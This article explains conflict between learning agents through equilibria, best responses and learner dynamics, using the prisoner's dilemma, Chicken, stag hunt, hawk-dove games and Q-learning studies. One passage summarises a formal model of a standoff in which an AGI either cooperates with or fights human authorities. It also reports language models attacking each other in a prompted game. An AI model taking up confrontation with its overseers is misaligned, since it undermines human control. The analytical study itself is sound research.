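# Equilibrium and best-response explanations of conflict between learning agents

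## What is claimed when a fight is explained by the game?

AI agents that learn in a shared environment sometimes come to attack, undercut or betray one another. Researchers explain such conflict in two main ways. An equilibrium or best-response explanation attributes it to the situation, in which hostility gives each agent its highest payoff given what the others do. A trait explanation attributes it to a tendency to attack that the agents carry from one situation to the next. Most of the terms used to distinguish the two explanations come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Below, "aggression" means any action that lowers another agent's payoff, whatever its cause.

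*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a simple case. Two software agents share a small grid where apples grow back some time after an agent collects them. Each apple earns an agent 1 point. Each agent can also fire a beam, which earns nothing, but two hits take the other agent off the grid for a while. The agents still learned to shoot at each other a good deal when apples were scarce, and shot less when they were plentiful.

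On the game-based reading, agents shoot to collect more apples, because an agent that removes its rival has the grid to itself until the rival returns. Leibo and colleagues take this view and call competition over the apples the only potential motivation for shooting. On the trait reading, training has produced agents that would keep shooting even on a grid full of apples or in some other game. The scoring rule gave no reward for doing harm, which rules out one version of the trait reading, but the agents could still have developed a habit of shooting where it helped them collect apples and kept it after conditions changed.

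### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

An agent is anything that selects actions and for which some outcomes rank above others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that many game theorists want the theory to cover bees and firms as well as people, so the word "agent" doesn't imply an inner life. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it observes.

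Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent starts with more or less random actions, receives a number (the reward) after each step, and adjusts its estimates of each action's long-run payoff. As training goes on, it takes the action with the highest estimate more and more often. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the long-run payoff is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In the apple game γ was normally 0.99 per step, so an agent could give up a few apples to aim at its rival and recover the loss while the rival was away. Each agent learned separately and treated the other as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about what the other was learning.

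Game theorists usually leave out the apples and beams and write down only the payoffs. Suppose agents A and B each choose once, simultaneously, between keeping the peace and attacking. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the peace | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the peace, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking. So attacking is A's best response, the policy that earns it the most given what B does, whichever choice B makes. The same holds for B. Mutual attack is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Mutual peace would give each agent 3 instead of 1, but it is not an equilibrium, because either agent could gain by attacking.

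This is the prisoner's dilemma. Leibo and colleagues call the two incentives to attack greed (attacking a peaceful player yields 4 rather than 3) and fear (attacking an attacker yields 1 rather than 0). A promise of peace does not help if nothing enforces it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player who is sure that the other will keep the bargain does best by breaking it.

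In a repeated game, the same agents face the same table round after round, and a policy can depend on what happened earlier. An agent can then reward or punish the other's past play to induce cooperation later, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* introduces the repeated version. Suppose each agent keeps the peace until the other attacks, then attacks in every round after that. An attack now gains 1 point once (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the agents give later rounds enough weight, peace is an equilibrium. But repetition does not guarantee peace, because attacking in every round is also an equilibrium. A peaceful round against an agent that always attacks earns 0 instead of 1.

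### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who blames a fight on the game may mean that the payoffs make attack the best response whatever the others do. This is true in the one-round table, where no peaceful outcome is stable and agents that learn well enough should end up fighting, however they started.

A different claim is that the game has several equilibria and the agents reached a hostile one. If a lone attacker in the table got 2 instead of 4, an agent facing a peaceful partner would get 3 for peace and 2 for attacking. Against an attacker, it would still get 0 for peace and 1 for attacking. Agents would then have no reason to attack out of greed, but they could still attack out of fear, so mutual peace and mutual attack would both be equilibria. (Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone.) The payoffs alone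 would not explain a fight in this game. The explanation would also need an account of equilibrium selection, the process that led these agents to this equilibrium, which might depend on what they expected of each other or on accidents early in training.

Attacking is the best response to an attacker in both tables, so a fighting agent is playing a best response in either situation. Finding that an agent's aggression is a best response is therefore informative, but it does not show whether peace was also available.

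*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which simulated play in several textbook games, gives a small example of agents settling on different equilibria. In the stag hunt, most pairings moved towards the better equilibrium, but some ended in the worse one, and some in a mixed equilibrium where each player picks each action half the time. A stag hunt involves no attacks, so the result is relevant to how players can miss the better outcome but offers little evidence about aggression.

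Whether two sides were trapped in a bad equilibrium or had no good one available can depend on a single quantity, such as what one side would gain or lose by fighting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a standoff between human authorities and an AGI, a hypothetical AI system with general abilities. The humans either trust or pre-empt, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI would lose by confrontation, the standoff can be a security dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both sides attack and another in which neither does, and expectations matter a great deal. If the AGI would lose nothing or would gain, the peaceful equilibrium disappears, because the humans would pre-empt an AGI with that incentive. The result is a theorem about payoffs that the paper stipulates, so it is not evidence about what any real system would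 gain.

The trait claim, by contrast, holds that the agents have a tendency to attack that persists across games, partners and payoffs, including games where attacking loses points. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) offers suggestive evidence for this kind of claim. It scored language models on their behaviour in five games, such as how often a model refused to swerve in Chicken, and found that two underlying dimensions captured 69% of the differences between models. It interprets these dimensions as competitiveness and trust in the opponent. However, each dimension is a weighted blend of scores from different games, so a model can rank as competitive because of its play in only some of them, which would not establish a tendency that persists across games.

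These claims can also be true together. An agent disposed to distrust its partners would tend to reach the hostile equilibrium wherever one existed.

Watching the fight usually won't distinguish these claims. If two agents attack each other in every round, the record covers only one cell of the table, mutual attack. It doesn't show what a lone attacker would have earned, so it fits the original table, the altered one, and a pair of agents that would attack under any payoffs. Lehtinen (2011) makes the general point in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, arguing against the game theorist Ken Binmore, who held that a player's choices define its payoffs. Lehtinen argues that players never get to choose among all the outcomes of a game, and that an observer sees only the outcomes that equilibrium play reaches. To distinguish the claims, someone has to vary the partners,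 the payoffs or the game.

### Why "game or preferences" is a loose contrast

A game's payoffs already represent what the agents prefer, so the game and the agents' preferences are not rival causes of a fight. Lehtinen notes that game theorists have long treated payoffs as a complete description of what may motivate the players. If the agents cared about each other's welfare, the payoffs would have to reflect it, and the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

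A prisoner's dilemma does not require selfish players either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints who care little for themselves. One wants to feed the hungry children of Calcutta and the other wants to feed those of Bogota. They can face a prisoner's dilemma over which city to nominate for an aid agency's money. On this account, "the logic of the prisoners' situation, not their psychology" traps players in the bad outcome.

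A taste for harm can also be included in the payoff table, and here the loose contrast is misleading. In the altered table, a lone attacker gets 2 and peace is an equilibrium. Suppose each agent now gets an extra 1.5 whenever it attacks, simply because it likes attacking. A lone attacker gets 3.5, which beats 3, and a mutual attacker gets 2.5, which beats 0, so attacking is again the best response whatever the other agent does. A defender of the game-based explanation could say that the agents were only responding to their payoffs. This would be true but uninformative, because it is the taste for harm that makes attacking the best response.

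The game-based explanation is worth arguing about only if it is the narrower claim that payoffs with no special reward for harm are enough to produce the aggression. On this account, the agents have preferences but don't need a preference for harm. The claim is substantive in the apple game because the experimenters wrote the scoring rule, and anyone can check that it counts only apples.

### The payoffs on paper and the payoffs an agent pursues

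Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, distinguishes a game from what he calls a game protocol, which consists of the rules and the material results, usually money. A game consists of the protocol and the players' actual preferences over everything that can happen. Experimenters who study people generally control the protocol but assume the preferences.

Weibull's example is the ultimatum experiment, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, neither gets anything. If people care only about their own money, the second person should accept even a small share. Many refuse, and researchers first took the refusals as evidence against game theory. Weibull answers that the experiments refuted a set of assumptions, one of which was false to begin with, namely that people prefer a small sum to nothing however it was offered. Someone who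 would rather have nothing than accept an insulting offer plays a best response by refusing. Even in a simpler version, where the proposer can offer only half or a tenth and the responder can refuse only the tenth, there are three possible courses of play. Each person can rank them in six ways, so one protocol is compatible with 36 different games.

The same gap exists, and may be wider, for a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage. Reward directly shapes a reinforcement learner's policy, step by step. But a researcher can describe payoffs in a language model's prompt, the text that sets its task, without the model receiving any reward. How the model responds to the described payoffs depends on earlier training that may have had nothing to do with the game.

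Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model play each other, choosing in each round between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers: attacking a passive opponent was best, followed by both doing nothing, then mutual attack, then doing nothing while under attack. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above have the same order. Any attack ended the game, and the models were not told how many rounds there would be. Over twenty games each, Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini mostly fought.

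All the models were given the same ranking, so the ranking cannot explain why they differed. Sonnet may pursue something other than what the prompt describes, such as the considerate manner that developers train into assistants. It may also have followed the ranking and expected restraint from its opponent. Doing nothing could then be a sensible policy, since an attack would have ruled out further peaceful rounds. The models wrote down reasons for their moves, but Chupilkin warns against reading these as direct access to a psychological state. For a language model, then, "attack was the best response" is a statement about the prompt, unless separate evidence shows that the model pursues the payoffs described there.

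### Rules, training or agent

The explanation matters in practice because it affects what one would change. In the original table, where a lone attacker gets 4, an operator could fine an agent 2 points for every attack. Attacking a peaceful agent would then earn 2, compared with 3 for keeping the peace, and attacking an attacker would earn −1, compared with 0. Peace would be the best response whatever the other agent does, so agents that pursue these payoffs and keep learning should stop fighting. Economists use the term mechanism design for changing the rules so that agents' own incentives lead to a better outcome.

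If the operator instead fines only lone attackers, the game becomes the altered table with two equilibria. Two agents that already fight may well continue, because whichever stops first gets 0 instead of 1. Peace is also an equilibrium, so the remaining problem is in training. Whether the agents reach peace depends on which partners they learn with, where they start, and whether anything changes both agents' behavior at once.

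If the agents have the taste for attacking described above, worth 1.5 points, even the general fine does not deter them. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3.5, compared with 3 for keeping the peace, and attacking an attacker is worth 0.5, compared with 0. The operator would need a heavier fine or a different agent. But replacing the agent is the wrong remedy when the payoffs cause the fighting. A new agent that learns under the original table has the same reason to attack, and an agent built never to attack would score 0 in every round against an attacker.

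## How can attacking be the best reply for agents that prefer peace?

Two agents can both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack and still each have a reason to attack. Whether they have one depends on four payoffs, which Leibo and colleagues label with the customary letters. Each agent gets R (reward) from mutual peace and P (punishment) from mutual attack. When only one agent attacks, the attacker gets T (temptation) and the victim gets S (the sucker's payoff). The term "punishment" doesn't imply that anyone is enforcing an agreement.

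A game is a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: mutual peace is better than mutual attack.
- R > S: mutual peace is better than being the lone victim.
- 2R > T + S: mutual peace is better than an even chance of being the lone attacker or the lone victim.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The agents prefer peace in the sense given by the first two conditions, and the last condition gives them a motive to attack anyway. Greed is the payoff difference T − R, and fear is the payoff difference P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly excludes any feeling or thought process that the everyday words might suggest.

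Leibo and colleagues give payoffs for three standard games. In one of them, Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Swerving counts as keeping the peace, and driving on counts as attacking.

| | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
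| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

How much each motive counts depends on what an agent expects. If it thinks the other will attack with probability p, then attacking instead of keeping the peace changes its expected payoff by

p(P − S) + (1 − p)(T − R).

Let p be the probability that the other agent attacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking yields 1 more than staying peaceful whatever p is, so it is always the better response. In the stag hunt the difference is 2p − 1, so attacking is better only when the other agent is more likely than not to attack. In Chicken it is 1 − 2p, so attacking is better only when the other agent is more likely to stay peaceful.

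Fear is the only motive for attacking in the stag hunt, but a little doubt about the other side may be enough to cause an attack. If an agent that stayed peaceful while the other attacked got −3 instead of 0, fear would rise from 1 to 4, and attacking would be the best response whenever the chance of being attacked exceeded one in five.

An agent that only maximises its payoff should ignore the sizes of greed and fear in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but people seem to take them into account. *Cooperation in PD Games*, an experiment with four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played for money, found that the fear and greed payoffs, suitably rescaled, were important predictors of what people chose. Success in coordinating on the better outcome in earlier games also made cooperation more likely. The subjects therefore probably cared about more than the money, although they did respond to the monetary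 incentives. This is the gap that Weibull describes between a game protocol and a game.

### Chicken and the mixed equilibrium

Chicken contains greed but no fear. Against an attacker, keeping the peace earns 1 and attacking back earns 0, so the best response is to keep the peace. This produces two equilibria, one where A attacks and B keeps the peace, and one where the roles are reversed. In each, the attacker gets 4 and the other agent gets 1. Mutual attack is not an equilibrium, because either agent would do better by keeping the peace. Two agents that attack each other in every round of Chicken are therefore not playing best responses, though they would be if they did the same in the prisoner's dilemma.

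The game has one more equilibrium, in which both agents follow the same policy. Suppose each attacks with probability p, independently of the other. An agent that keeps the peace earns 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p on average, and an agent that attacks earns 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p. These are equal when p is 1/2, where both options earn 2. Any mixture of them also earns 2, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium because each agent chooses its action at random.

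Both agents attack in a quarter of encounters, exactly one attacks in half, and neither does in the remaining quarter. The average payoff is 2, less than the 3 each would get from mutual peace. When both attack, either agent could have got 1 instead of 0 by not attacking. But an agent that must choose before it knows the other's choice has no better policy available, so a fight is not by itself evidence that either agent played badly.

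In a mixed equilibrium, each agent's attack rate depends on the other agent's payoffs, because the rate has to leave the other agent indifferent. If P, the payoff from a collision, fell from 0 to −2, the agents would be indifferent at p = 1/4, and both would attack in only one encounter in sixteen.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists found the same structure when they asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Males of many snake species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would be bad for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked instead for an advantage to the individual animal.

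Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five policies, 2,000 for each pairing. A "hawk" always used dangerous tactics until it was injured or its opponent retreated. A "mouse" never used them, and retreated as soon as its opponent used them. Winning added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Hawks averaged 80 against mice, so a lone hawk among mice does very well. But hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while a mouse that met a hawk averaged 19.5, so a lone mouse among hawks does better than they do. The stable policy of the five was to retaliate, using dangerous tactics only when the opponent did.

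The 1973 paper has no formula for how many hawks to expect. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, derived one from a simpler game with two policies. Hawks escalate until one side is injured or retreats. Doves display, and retreat if the opponent escalates. The prize is worth V and an injury costs C (Maynard Smith and Parker wrote D). The entries are the payoffs to the animal on the left:

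| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks have equal chances of winning and of being hurt, and two doves have equal chances of winning the prize without injury. Greed here is V/2, which is always positive. Fear is (V − C)/2, which is positive only if the prize is worth more than an injury costs. So when V is above C, the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma and everyone should escalate. When V is below C, they have the order of Chicken. (Strictly, the game misses the third condition for a social dilemma by a hair: 2R and T + S both equal V, because one prize changes hands however the contest goes.)

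If a share p of the population plays hawk, hawks and doves do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

and this gives p = V/C. With V = 2 and C = 8, a quarter play hawk. A hawk then earns −3 in a quarter of its encounters and 2 in the rest, for an average of 0.75. A dove earns 0 in a quarter and 1 in the rest, also 0.75. A population made up entirely of doves would average 1, but any hawk that appeared in it would earn 2.

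Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, explains what makes such a balance stable. A policy is evolutionarily stable if it does better against itself than any alternative does against it. If an alternative does equally well, the established policy must do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. At the hawk-dove balance, every policy does equally well against the established one, so stability depends on the second condition. Against a mutant that escalates with probability q, the established policy earns (C/2)(p − q)² more than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive whenever q differs from p. When hawks become too common, they earn less than doves and their share falls. When they become too rare, they earn more and their share rises.

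The rate of fighting follows from the same formula:

| Prize V | Injury cost C | Share playing hawk | Encounters between two hawks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 8 | All | All | 1 |

Doubling the prize from 2 to 4 doubles the share of hawks and quadruples the number of fights between them. A prize of 6 leaves the animals no better off than a prize of 2, because the extra fighting cancels the gain. Doubling the harm from an injury from 8 to 16 raises the average payoff, because the number of fights falls by a larger factor than the harm rises.

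Greater danger can encourage attack as well as deter it. According to Maynard Smith and Price, raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 0.10 to 0.90 would make the hawk policy stable in their simulation, by favouring pre-emptive strikes. Contestants moved in turn, so the first to strike would usually disable its opponent before the opponent could reply. Penalising an uninjured retreat as heavily as a serious injury would also favour all-out fighting. The effect of harm depends on who bears it. In the hawk-dove table, a higher C hurts animals that meet attack with attack, which lowers P and discourages fighting. Harm to whoever waits or gives way lowers S instead, which creates fear.

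### Fixed attackers inside an equilibrium

If attacking and keeping the peace earn the same payoff in a mixed equilibrium, why would an agent attack with a probability of exactly one quarter?

A population can follow a mixed policy without any member varying its behavior. Maynard Smith and Parker note that the members may all be identical, each varying its behavior with the right probabilities, or each may always do the same thing, with the different types present in the right proportions. John Nash had already seen something similar. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, quotes a passage from Nash's 1949 thesis on a "mass action" interpretation, in which the average behavior of a population forms the equilibrium. The participants have to learn from experience, but they don't need to understand the game or reason in complicated ways.

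With V = 2 and C = 8 as before, suppose every agent in one large population plays hawk a quarter of the time. In another, a quarter of the agents always play hawk and the rest never do. If agents meet at random and can't recognise each other, anyone in either population faces a hawk with probability 1/4. In both, two hawks meet in one encounter in sixteen and everyone gets an average payoff of 0.75, so someone who saw only the totals could not tell the populations apart.

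The hawks in the second population do have a trait, since they attack every partner they meet. The equilibrium explanation is also true of that population, because no agent in it could gain by switching. An agent's type explains why that agent attacked, while the payoffs explain why a quarter of the agents are hawks rather than half.

Whether agents randomise or are fixed as hawks or doves affects what a test on individuals can show. If injuries become less severe and C falls from 8 to 4, the equilibrium share of hawks rises to a half. Randomising agents that adapt would each attack more often. Fixed hawks would behave as before, and their share would rise only as selection or further training produced more of them. An equilibrium explanation can therefore hold for the population even if an individual doesn't react to a change in payoffs. If C stays at 8 and the hawks are removed, an attacker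 among the remaining doves would get 2 and a dove 1, so if the doves can still learn, some of them will start attacking until hawks make up a quarter again. The peace would last only if the remaining agents were fixed too and nobody replaced the ones removed.

The hawks in this example value the prize and the injury just as the doves do. But a trait that changes how an agent values outcomes, like the taste for harm described earlier, can change the equilibrium. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* gave simulated learners motives that altered how they perceived the payoffs of Chicken. With power-motivated agents, the game remained Chicken, and one agent came to exploit the other. Achievement-motivated agents most commonly perceived a game in which caution was best whatever the other agent did, and the simulated pairs moved towards mutual caution.

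Fixed hawks and doves seem to exist in nature, though biologists took a long time to document a case. *The hawk–dove game in a sexually reproducing species explains a colourful polymorphism* (Kokko, Griffith and Pryke, 2014) presents the Gouldian finch as the first real population with inherited types of this kind. The aggressive birds have red heads and dominate the others, which have black heads. Red birds spread through populations where they are rare, but Kokko and colleagues found that they do badly once they become common, because they care less well for their young. In the original model, hawks do badly because of injury. The balance also requires birds to mate mostly with their own colour, which the original game leaves out because it assumes asexual reproduction. Despite these differences, aggression is innate in some finches, and its payoff depends on how many others share it.

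Fixed types and randomisers are no longer equivalent when agents can tell whom they are facing. The best reply to a known hawk is to retreat at once, so a hawk that others recognise wins without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price suggest this as an explanation of musth, a periodic state of frenzy in male elephants. A dark secretion runs down the animal's face, and other elephants, which can't fake this sign, keep away. Reputation can have similar effects. In *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, Johnstone (2001) extended the hawk-dove game to bystanders that watch fights and adjust their behaviour towards the contestants, and found that some eavesdropping is beneficial if losing an escalated fight is harmful enough.

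Agents that can distinguish roles may stop randomising. Maynard Smith and Parker show that when V is below C and both contestants know which of them arrived first, the rule "escalate if first, retreat if second" is stable, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. The opposite rule is also stable. Two identical agents following either rule never fight, but an observer who saw one of them only in the escalating role would think it was the aggressive one.

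With only two agents, there is no population to average over, so the fixed and random versions produce different outcomes. In Chicken, a permanent attacker earns 4 and a permanent yielder earns 1 in every round, and they never collide. Two agents that randomise average 2 each and collide in a quarter of rounds.

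## Why do identical agents fight in some runs and not in others?

In a stag hunt, two copies of the same agent can keep the peace in one run and fight in the next, although the payoffs are the same. Let q be an agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will keep the peace. With the earlier payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), keeping the peace is the better choice only if q is above 1/2. If P rises to 2, keeping the peace still has an expected payoff of 4q, but attacking has an expected payoff of 2 + q, so the threshold rises to 2/3, even though mutual peace still gives both agents their highest payoff.

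Suppose each agent starts with a guess about q, revises it after every round based on what its partner did, and plays the best response to its current estimate. If P is 1 and both agents start at 0.6, both keep the peace and their estimates rise towards 1. If both start at 0.4, both attack and their estimates fall towards 0. If one starts high and the other low, the outcome depends on whose estimate crosses 1/2 first. When P is 2, agents that both start at 0.6 also fight.

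An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. If the two agents start with the same estimate, the basins for peace and attack are equally large when P is 1, and the attack basin covers two-thirds of the range of starting estimates when P is 2.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a related idea, risk dominance, to choose between equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Peace is risk-dominant if R + S is greater than T + P, or equivalently, if greed and fear add up to less than zero. With P = 1, R + S and T + P both equal 4, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. With P = 2, attack is risk-dominant.

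Carlsson and van Damme (1991), in *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games*, compared this theory's answers about which equilibrium players should choose with those of two rival theories. The theory also does not fully predict what people do. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments with a new one and found that people choose the cooperative action more often when it is risk-dominant, but that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for the efficient outcome.

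For some learning algorithms, the same inequality predicts how long agents spend in each equilibrium. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied a reinforcement learner playing the stag hunt against itself. Chance variation in its experience occasionally moved it from one equilibrium to the other. If peace is risk-dominant and the learner rarely experiments, it tends to leave attack sooner than it leaves peace, so it spends more time at peace.

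### How a learner's settings decide the outcome

Most of the theory concerns Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff from taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in situation s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random.

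**Memory** determines which equilibria exist. An agent that remembers nothing can't make its choice depend on what its partner did. If it remembers the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it faces four situations and has 16 possible policies, which makes 256 pairs. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list the three policies that can form an equilibrium when both agents use them:

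- Always attack.
- Grim trigger: keep the peace only after a round in which both did.
- Win-stay, lose-shift: keep the peace after any round in which both agents did the same thing, and attack otherwise.

Always attacking is an equilibrium for any discount factor γ. Under the conditions Geng and colleagues derive, grim trigger is also an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1) when γ is above 1/3, and win-stay, lose-shift is one when γ is above 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is never an equilibrium. Against a partner using it, an agent with γ above 1/3 does better by never attacking, because retaliating leads to more attacks, and an agent with a lower γ does better by always attacking.

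**Initial values** can decide which of these equilibria the agents reach. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved this for two players that share one table. Their conditions can be worked through with the payoffs above, γ = 0.6 and no exploration. Suppose both players attacked in the last round and the table starts like this:

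| Last round | Estimate for keeping the peace | Estimate for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Both attacked** | 3 | 4 |
| **Both kept the peace** | 5 | 6 |

Attacking has the higher estimate in both rows, so both players attack and get 1 each. The 4 in the table falls towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, the value of attacking forever. When it drops below 3, both players switch to peace and get 3 each. Attacking still has the higher estimate in the second row, so they attack again, and for a while they alternate between peace and attack. As they alternate, the 6 falls towards 4.375, the value of alternating. Once it drops below 5, the players also choose peace after mutual peace. The estimate for doing so rises towards 7.5 and they keep choosing peace, having learned win-stay, lose-shift.

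If we change the 3 in the table to 2, the estimate for attacking levels off at 2.5, never falls below 2, and the players attack in every round. A one-point difference in one starting estimate therefore determines whether the players end up permanently at war or permanently at peace. When a neural network replaces the table, the initial estimates come from random weights, so two runs of the same program can start in different basins of attraction.

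The shared table makes peace easier to reach because both players switch at the same moment. Separate learners may switch at different times, and one that switches alone gets a payoff of 0. But Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to players that explore, and saw similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks.

Exploration affects how long a mistaken estimate survives. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose two learners without memory are at peace. One tries an attack at random, gets a payoff of 4, and starts attacking. The other gets 0 for staying peaceful and soon attacks too. Both now get 1, so their estimates for attacking fall. Once these drop below the estimates for peace, which neither learner has updated lately, both return to peace.

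In the one-round game, Geng and colleagues find that this kind of peace is possible if the agents start with optimistic estimates and their exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), where keeping the peace lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The prisoner's dilemma above has this form with b = 3 and c = 1 (plus one point added to every payoff), so the limit is about 0.42. Attacking is always the better action, and agents that explore more are more likely to learn this.

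An agent can gain by exploring more than its partner. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated learners without memory and found that the one with the higher exploration rate learns sooner that attacking increases its reward, then exploits the slower one until it learns this too.

**The learning rate** also matters, though the evidence is less clear. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two-player results range from high cooperation to low cooperation to complete defection, depending on α and γ. Differences in learning rate between agents may matter more than the average rate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), variation in learning rates within a population could determine whether it ended in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation.

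### Time spent at peace

An agent that never stops exploring never settles for good. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore ask what share of the time learners spend in each pattern of play. They assume that an equilibrium is fragile if, in at least one situation, the best action's estimate is only slightly higher than the other's, because a little noise can then reverse the order. On this basis, peace through win-stay, lose-shift should outlast mutual attack if the discount factor is above

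2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

The bracket in the numerator is greed plus fear, the same sum that determines risk dominance. For the prisoner's dilemma above, with an exploration rate of 0.1, the formula gives a required discount factor of about 1.31. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so attack should prevail, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium of the game without exploration for any γ above 1/2. If a lone attacker got 3.2 instead of 4, the required discount factor would fall to about 0.77.

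The formula is a heuristic, but it predicted well in simulations. Meylahn and Schäfer tested 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. The formula's predictions of which side would prevail scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The researchers confined the main tests to settings where the starting point usually no longer affected the result by the end of the run. With slower learning or less exploration, runs from different starting points could still differ after 200 million rounds. Grim trigger hardly appeared, presumably because one stray attack ends the peace and only a rare coincidence of peaceful moves restores it.

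### When the agents never reach an equilibrium

Some learners don't settle even in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, ran two Q-learners without memory on a version where a lone attacker gets 5. Each learner chose an action with a probability that rose smoothly with the action's estimated value, and the discount factor γ was 0.8. In one run, the agents started with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 of keeping the peace, and seemed to settle on mutual peace for about two million rounds. Then one agent came to attack almost always while the other still kept the peace about a quarter of the time. Eventually the two began taking turns as the main attacker and continued to do so indefinitely.

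The cause is again that agents rarely update their estimates for actions they rarely take. While one agent mostly attacks, its estimate for peace is out of date and catches up slowly. Once it does, the agent becomes more peaceful, and attacking brings its partner more reward than before. The partner quickly updates its estimate for attacking and starts to attack almost all the time. This lowers the reward the first agent can get, so its estimate for attacking drops and it becomes more peaceful still. Then the roles reverse. With γ below about 0.75, the cycle disappears and both agents end up keeping the peace in about 23% of rounds, a softened version of the equilibrium.

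Someone who stopped the run after a million rounds would report that the agents had learned to cooperate, but a later snapshot might show one exploiting the other. Even then, the agents would not have settled on a hostile equilibrium. Attacking is always the better action in this game, so the payoffs explain why it was better at that moment but not why the fight broke out when it did. The timing depended on which estimates were out of date.

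Randomness can also sustain cycles that would otherwise die out. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011), agents gradually forgot old experience and learned from small samples. Random variation in those samples kept pushing them away from a resting point, and learning amplified these pushes into regular swings between cooperation and defection. Policies can also cycle without fighting. When Geng and colleagues let agents choose among whole policies for the repeated game, the agents passed through constant attack and tit-for-tat, then circled among three other policies while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

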